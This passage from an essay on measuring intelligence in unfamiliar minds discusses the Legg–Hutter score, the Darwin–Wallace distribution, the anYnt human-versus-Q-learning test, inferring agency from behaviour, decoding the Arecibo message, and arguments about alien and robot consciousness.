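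A swarm can therefore choose well even though no member knows all the options or ranks them. This is hard to reconcile with the descriptive claim unless we say that the swarm as a whole has hypotheses and plans. The limit claim is easier to apply because it concerns only how well the swarm performs.

Some groups do not have consistent preferences. Suppose a colony has three equal factions choosing among sites A, B and C. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No utility function describes the colony's preferences, even though each member has one. An alien civilisation could be like this, so studying its individual members might tell us little about what it would do as a whole.

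*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) calls the clear distinction between agent and environment a strong assumption and notes that intelligent agents do not appear ready-made. In nature, the boundary around an agent can form gradually, and one agent can contain others.

### Worlds full of other minds

Minds on Earth evolved among predators, rivals, partners and prey, but the Legg–Hutter score may give almost no weight to environments that contain other agents. In 2011 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argued that on many reference machines, an environment drawn from the universal prior is extremely unlikely to contain another agent. They proposed an alternative to that prior, the Darwin–Wallace distribution, named after the naturalists who developed the theory of natural selection.

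The idea is to let the agents in an environment evolve before testing an agent in it. Agents that do well become more common in the next generation. After many generations, the environments that count most contain agents that have survived competition with each other.

Suppose an animal searches for food that other animals have hidden under one of two stones. Simple hiders always use the left stone. Cunning hiders use whichever stone the searcher did not look under last time. At first 90 per cent of hiders are simple, but cunning ones leave twice as many offspring, so after ten generations more than 99 per cent are cunning.

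| Searcher | Food found in the first generation | Food found after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Always looks left | 90% | 1% |
| Switches stones every time | 55% | Nearly 100% |

The ranking reverses although the stones and the rules of hiding stay the same. A searcher that worked out which kind of hider it was facing would do well in both cases. By this standard, a general mind has to understand how others respond to it, which is the kind of problem reflective oracles were designed to handle. An agent could score well under the universal prior while being poor at such understanding.

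Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that their distribution is uncomputable in many ways and leaves many choices open. Its results depend on the starting agents, the physical surroundings and the number of generations. The searchers would also evolve, so the test would keep changing. Each inhabited planet could have its own version, and a mind that coped with every rival on one planet might be easy to deceive on another.

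The distribution is also designed to favour social and competitive minds. The ocean in Lem's *Solaris*, alone on its planet, might understand everything there and still score badly, because nothing had ever tried to outwit it.

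## Using the model to recognise and measure unfamiliar minds

Nobody can run an agent in every environment the formula covers. To measure an octopus, a program or an alien, researchers have to turn the formula into a finite set of tasks that each subject can attempt. The claim that the formula can measure unfamiliar minds holds only if they can do this without favouring subjects like the researchers.

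### From a formula to a test

A puzzle that measures intelligence in humans may not measure it in other minds, though people often assume it will. In the late 1990s José Hernández-Orallo built the C-test, a set of letter series graded by a computable version of Kolmogorov complexity. An easy series is a, d, g, j (the next letter is m), and a harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the next is g). People's results agreed well with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that did fairly well on many IQ tests, although nobody thought it was intelligent.

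*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an interactive test for any biological or artificial system, including future ones. The anYnt project then tried to build it. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) explains why it isn't enough to draw environments at random with Legg and Hutter's weights. An environment with a complexity of one bit would come up half the time, so the tester would keep drawing the same few trivial environments. The tester would also learn nothing about the agent from some environments, such as one that always gives the same reward. A long program doesn't guarantee a difficult environment either, because its complicated parts may lie where the agent never goes.

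The project therefore allows only environments in which the agent's actions can always affect its rewards. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must have an expected reward of 0. Otherwise, a score of 0.6 might mean only that even random actions score well in that environment.

The full test also adapts to the subject. It starts with very simple environments and very fast exchanges, then makes the environments harder if the subject does well and slows the exchanges if it does badly. The result depends on the complexity and speed the subject can handle. The tester can stop at any time, but a longer test gives a more accurate result.

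Every subject gets the same abstract task through a different interface. A program might receive a string of characters, a person might see coloured squares, and a dolphin might hear whistles. The interface must not give away part of the solution or hide anything the subject needs.

### Twenty people and a learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified, non-adaptive version of the test to 20 students and staff from a university department. They gave the same tasks to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.

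The test had seven exercises. In each one, the subject moved around a set of connected cells, from three in the smallest exercise to nine in the largest. Two characters called Good and Evil moved around the same cells, each repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Good left rewards and Evil left penalties. Both appeared as neutral symbols, so the subject had to work out which was which and then learn where Good would go next. The test took 350 moves, or a little over 20 minutes at four seconds a move.

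| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The difference in average reward between humans and Q-learning was not statistically significant. With so few subjects, the results are compatible with anything from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. Both did worse in more complex environments, so the test was at least sensitive to difficulty.

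Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test had failed to capture the real difference. They gave several possible reasons. Good and Evil never reacted to the subject, and the worlds were so small that a table could cover them. People couldn't use what they learned in one exercise in the next. The researchers had also tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings on random environments, while the people had no such preparation. But they suspected that the main fault was the universal distribution, which makes rich interaction very unlikely. The Darwin–Wallace distribution was an attempt to correct this.

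These explanations are plausible, but the researchers looked for them because they already believed that people were more intelligent. With an alien, nobody would know the right answer in advance or be able to tell a faulty test from a surprising result. Legg and Hutter had thought humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. If they were right, the test might have correctly measured the quantity they defined, but that quantity might not be what most people mean by intelligence.

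Using people as the standard avoids this problem. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test that counts how many actions a player needs to complete a level and compares that number with a human baseline. This works well for comparing AI systems with people, but an alien's score would partly reflect how much it had in common with the humans who designed the games.

### When the tester knows almost nothing

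In the anYnt experiment, the researchers knew who the subjects were, what they could perceive and what they would treat as a reward. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) consider what happens when testers know less and less of this.

| Level | What the tester has to find out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in advance of the test |
| 2 | The right speed and level of detail |
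| 3 | Also the channel, such as sound, light or chemicals |
| 4 | Also what the subject finds rewarding |
| 5 | Also whether there is a subject, and where it is |

At the second level, they define the subject's score as the best result it could get under any configuration:

$$U(\pi) = \max_{\theta}\, \lim_{t \to \infty} S(\pi, \theta, t)$$

Here π is the subject, θ is one combination of speed and level of detail, and S is the subject's overall result on the tasks after a test of length t under that combination.

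Suppose a slow, plant-like alien scores 0 when it has a second for each move, 0.3 when it has an hour and 0.6 when it has a day. It might do better still with a month. The tester can keep raising the score but can never be sure of having reached the maximum, so the test will tend to underestimate the subject. Doctors similarly underestimated Scott Routley, a Canadian whom they believed to be in a vegetative state. Brain scans later showed that he could answer yes-or-no questions by imagining things.

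A finite test can also pass a subject by luck. If a subject that acts at random has a 5 per cent chance of passing under any one configuration, it has a 99 per cent chance of passing at least once in 100 configurations. To rule out luck, the tester would have to repeat the test under the configuration that the subject passed. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also warn that a very long search might train the subject, making it more intelligent by the end of the test than it was at the start.

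If the tester knows what the subject finds rewarding but not how to communicate with it, one proposal is to start with very easy tasks. The subject may then succeed by accident, receive a reward and begin to pay attention. If the tester doesn't know what the subject finds rewarding either, the tester can watch its habits and see which changes it resists, as people do when they study animals.

At the fifth level, the tester may not know whether to look for an individual or a swarm. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this with the search for extraterrestrial signals. A signal of very low complexity, such as a steady pulse, suggests a natural source like a pulsar (a spinning star), while very high complexity suggests random noise. A message should have some structure without being completely repetitive, and its later parts should depend on earlier ones.

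A test also requires a two-way exchange, which is much harder over such distances. If the subject lived 50 light-years away, each action and response would take a century, and a test of 350 moves would take 35,000 years. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that, in the physical world, a fully universal test that works in a reasonable time is only a theoretical idea. They are more hopeful about simple virtual worlds and cases where the tester already has some of the information.

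### Goals or mechanisms?

Before testing something, we need a reason to think that it is an agent at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a way to calculate this from behaviour, based on Dennett's intentional stance. They compare two kinds of explanation. A device follows a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, while an agent has a goal and mostly does what would achieve it. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

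$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

M_g is the probability of the behaviour if an agent produced it, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. M_d is the corresponding average for devices.

Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but the idea that it "wants" to reach the ground doesn't. For a network that plays Go, the goal is the better description, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, while describing the network as a device would take a huge list of numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

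The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle heads straight for the magenta balloon, the agent explanation is about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. When it runs in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation is more than 200 million times as probable as the agent explanation.

In another case, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device explanation is about a trillion times as probable as the agent explanation if the observer assumes that an agent never changes its goal, but the agent explanation is about 700 trillion times as probable if the observer allows for occasional changes. The path is the same in both calculations, so an observer can be extremely confident and still be wrong because of an assumption about how agents behave.

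Orseau and colleagues note that using the universal prior for goals in their method would amount to inverting AIXI, because it would infer from a system's actions the goal that would lead AIXI to take them. This improves on merely claiming that every creature maximises some utility function, since a goal that lists everything a creature does takes a long program to state and so gets very little weight.

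The universal prior also causes a problem, because the possible devices then include a program that contains a planner and a goal and behaves exactly like an agent. The agent explanation can therefore be shorter than the device explanation by at most about the length of the planner, which limits the evidence for agency however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest using a prior that also penalises long computations. In their experiments, they avoided the problem by considering only simple devices and four goals, one for each balloon. With a limited list of goals, however, an alien pursuing something that the observer had not thought of might look like a device.

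### Agency and frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every measurement of agency depends on choices like these. It starts from a common definition of agency with four parts, each of which requires the observer to make a choice.

- An agent has a boundary. If a person is feeling their way with a stick, the observer can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
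- It is the source of its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not seem to be, but the answer can depend on which causes the observer includes.
- It has a goal. One could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees.
- It adapts. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

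Abel and colleagues call these choices a reference frame, and conclude that a system can be an agent in one frame and not in another. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition and a proof for later work. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another. Nobody has such rules for agency, so two observers with different frames might have no way to reconcile their results.

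Some frames are still better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict and explain. If we treat a wolf as having a goal, we can predict that it will look for a way around a fence between it and its prey. Treating a boulder as an agent doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from gravity. Human and alien observers could agree about the wolf and the boulder and still disagree about whether hives, forests or even the other observers are agents.

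Aliens might fail to recognise human intelligence. In *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022) imagine a species more intelligent than ours that sees people as just another form of life and does not recognise our equations, signals or buildings as the work of intelligent beings. They think this might be safer for us because the aliens would not see us as rivals, although the aliens could still harm us by accident. The scenario is possible but requires the aliens to be incurious. Even a crude adaptive test would soon show them that humans respond to changes in ways that fish do not.

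### Reading a message from an unknown sender

If an alien is too far away to test, a message may be all we have. In 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent 1,679 binary digits into space. Arranged in 73 rows of 23, they form a picture that includes a human figure and part of a DNA molecule. The senders chose 1,679 because it is the product of the primes 23 and 73, which they hoped would suggest the right arrangement.

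Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, look for the arrangement without such a hint. They lay out the digits in rows of every plausible width and estimate the complexity of each result. The right width should give one of the simplest pictures. For example, the string 100100100100 in rows of three gives the same row four times:

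- Rows of three: 100, 100, 100, 100
- Rows of four: 1001, 0010, 0100

Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, so the method divides each picture into small blocks and looks up an estimate for each block in a database of what small Turing machines produce. This can detect patterns that ordinary statistics miss. The digits of pi, for instance, pass statistical tests for randomness, although a short program generates them.

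The method found a drop in complexity at the correct width of the Arecibo picture. In a test with six other images, the correct width was the best candidate for four and among the top three for all six. With 102 pictures of everyday objects and scenes, the correct width had the lowest estimated complexity in about 80 per cent of cases. On the original Arecibo image, the method still worked when the researchers randomised 3 per cent of the digits, but not with much more. It tolerated far more noise after they enlarged the image by replacing each digit with a square of 36 copies. A receiver with only a string of digits would have to guess the width before enlarging the image this way.

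The method depends more on human choices than the paper's title suggests. Humans made all the test images, and neighbouring points in such images tend to be alike. The method also assumes that the message is a grid, has patterns and was meant to be understood by others. But an efficient civilisation might compress its signals for its own use until they looked like noise.

Finding the width is also only a first step. Zenil and colleagues say that the Arecibo pictures depend almost entirely on human visual conventions. A receiver that navigated by smell might arrange the digits correctly and still not know that one of the shapes was a person. The result still supports a modest form of the measurement claim, because a receiver that prefers short descriptions can learn something about a message while knowing very little about its sender.

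### Is the weather intelligent?

Stephen Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, argues that no abstract test could separate minds from everything else. He imagines a spacecraft that finds a planet covered in swirling patterns. The spacecraft sends a probe, the patterns change, it sends another, and something like a conversation begins. This exchange and the spacecraft's radio contact with Earth are both physical processes, although we would call the first mere physics.

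Wolfram bases his argument on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other. If that is right, the swirls perform computations as sophisticated as our brains do. He concludes that alien intelligence is all around us, for example in the weather, but is too different from ours for us to understand or communicate with it.

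Minsky had answered a similar suggestion about storms and streams by asking what problems they solve. He thought intelligence was the ability to solve new, hard problems, and that it differed from evolution in being faster. By his estimate, evolution took a trillion bird-years to discover flight, whereas people took hundreds of person-years. A coral reef is larger than a pyramid, but the animals that build it could not turn to a different kind of problem.

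Wolfram's principle, even if true, is about how sophisticated a computation is, while the Legg–Hutter score measures what an agent achieves with one. If we connected a storm to the anYnt test by translating its swirls into moves, it would presumably score about 0, because nothing would lead it towards Good or away from Evil. Someone could design an interface that translated the swirls into excellent moves, but then the interface would be solving the task. A fair test has to rule out such interfaces, and it is hard to say exactly how much computation an interface may do.

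Wolfram's objection is much stronger against attempts to identify minds by the complexity of their signals, because a storm can produce radio noise that is neither repetitive nor completely random. Orseau and colleagues look for purposes instead, and Wolfram himself says there is no obvious way to attribute purposes to the weather. Their method would probably classify the storm as a device, since no simple goal predicts what it does.

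### What no score covers

Doing well on all of these tests would not show whether an alien feels anything. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* that we should assume it does. Their argument uses neither a theory of consciousness nor a model of the ideal agent.

They call a species behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, whatever goes on inside it. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

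1. Behaviourally sophisticated species have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe.
2. Without evidence to the contrary, we should not assume that we occupy a special position, just as astronomers do not assume that Earth is at the centre of the universe.
3. If only we and a few others were conscious, we would be special in a striking way.
4. If some of these species were conscious and others were not, we should expect some important difference between them that explains it.
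5. So unless we find such a difference, we should assume that a behaviourally sophisticated alien is conscious.

The fourth step is necessary because the first three rule out only extreme luck. If one species in ten were conscious, we would be fairly lucky but not suspiciously so.

Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that consciousness matters in a way that having ten fingers doesn't, in reply to the possible objection that humans are special in countless ways. They compare consciousness to a royal flush, which matters more in poker than any other particular set of five cards. They suggest that one way to define a "special" hand is as one with a short description, which is close to the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity.

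A more serious difficulty is that only conscious beings can wonder at their luck. If one species in a thousand were conscious, each conscious species would be in our position and could use the same argument to reach a false conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Pober consider limiting the comparison to conscious observers, but then we could not use the argument to learn whether other species are conscious. They prefer to count any behaviourally sophisticated being as an observer. This avoids that problem, but a sceptic can reasonably ask why we should compare ourselves with beings that might experience nothing. The requirement that a difference in consciousness have some explanation seems to support their conclusion better.

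Schwitzgebel and Pober make an exception for mimics. A gopher snake shakes its tail like a rattlesnake because this frightens predators, so the shaking is not evidence of venom. Similarly, a toy's "hello" is not evidence of friendliness, because its designers chose the word knowing how children would react. They apply the same reasoning to language models, because their training begins with matching human text. They conclude that humanlike behaviour is weak evidence of consciousness in such systems, not that the systems lack it. They accept that the argument would not apply to a system trained mainly by acting in the world and being rewarded for the results.

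An alien and a robot could therefore have the same Legg–Hutter score and behave in equally sophisticated ways, but we would have reason to presume consciousness only in the alien. If Schneider is right that the oldest civilisations are artificial, this distinction may be hard to apply, because we would need to know a machine's history to tell whether it was a mimic. A machine built to seem like its makers would be one, but a machine that had developed its own ways of communicating over a million years might not be.
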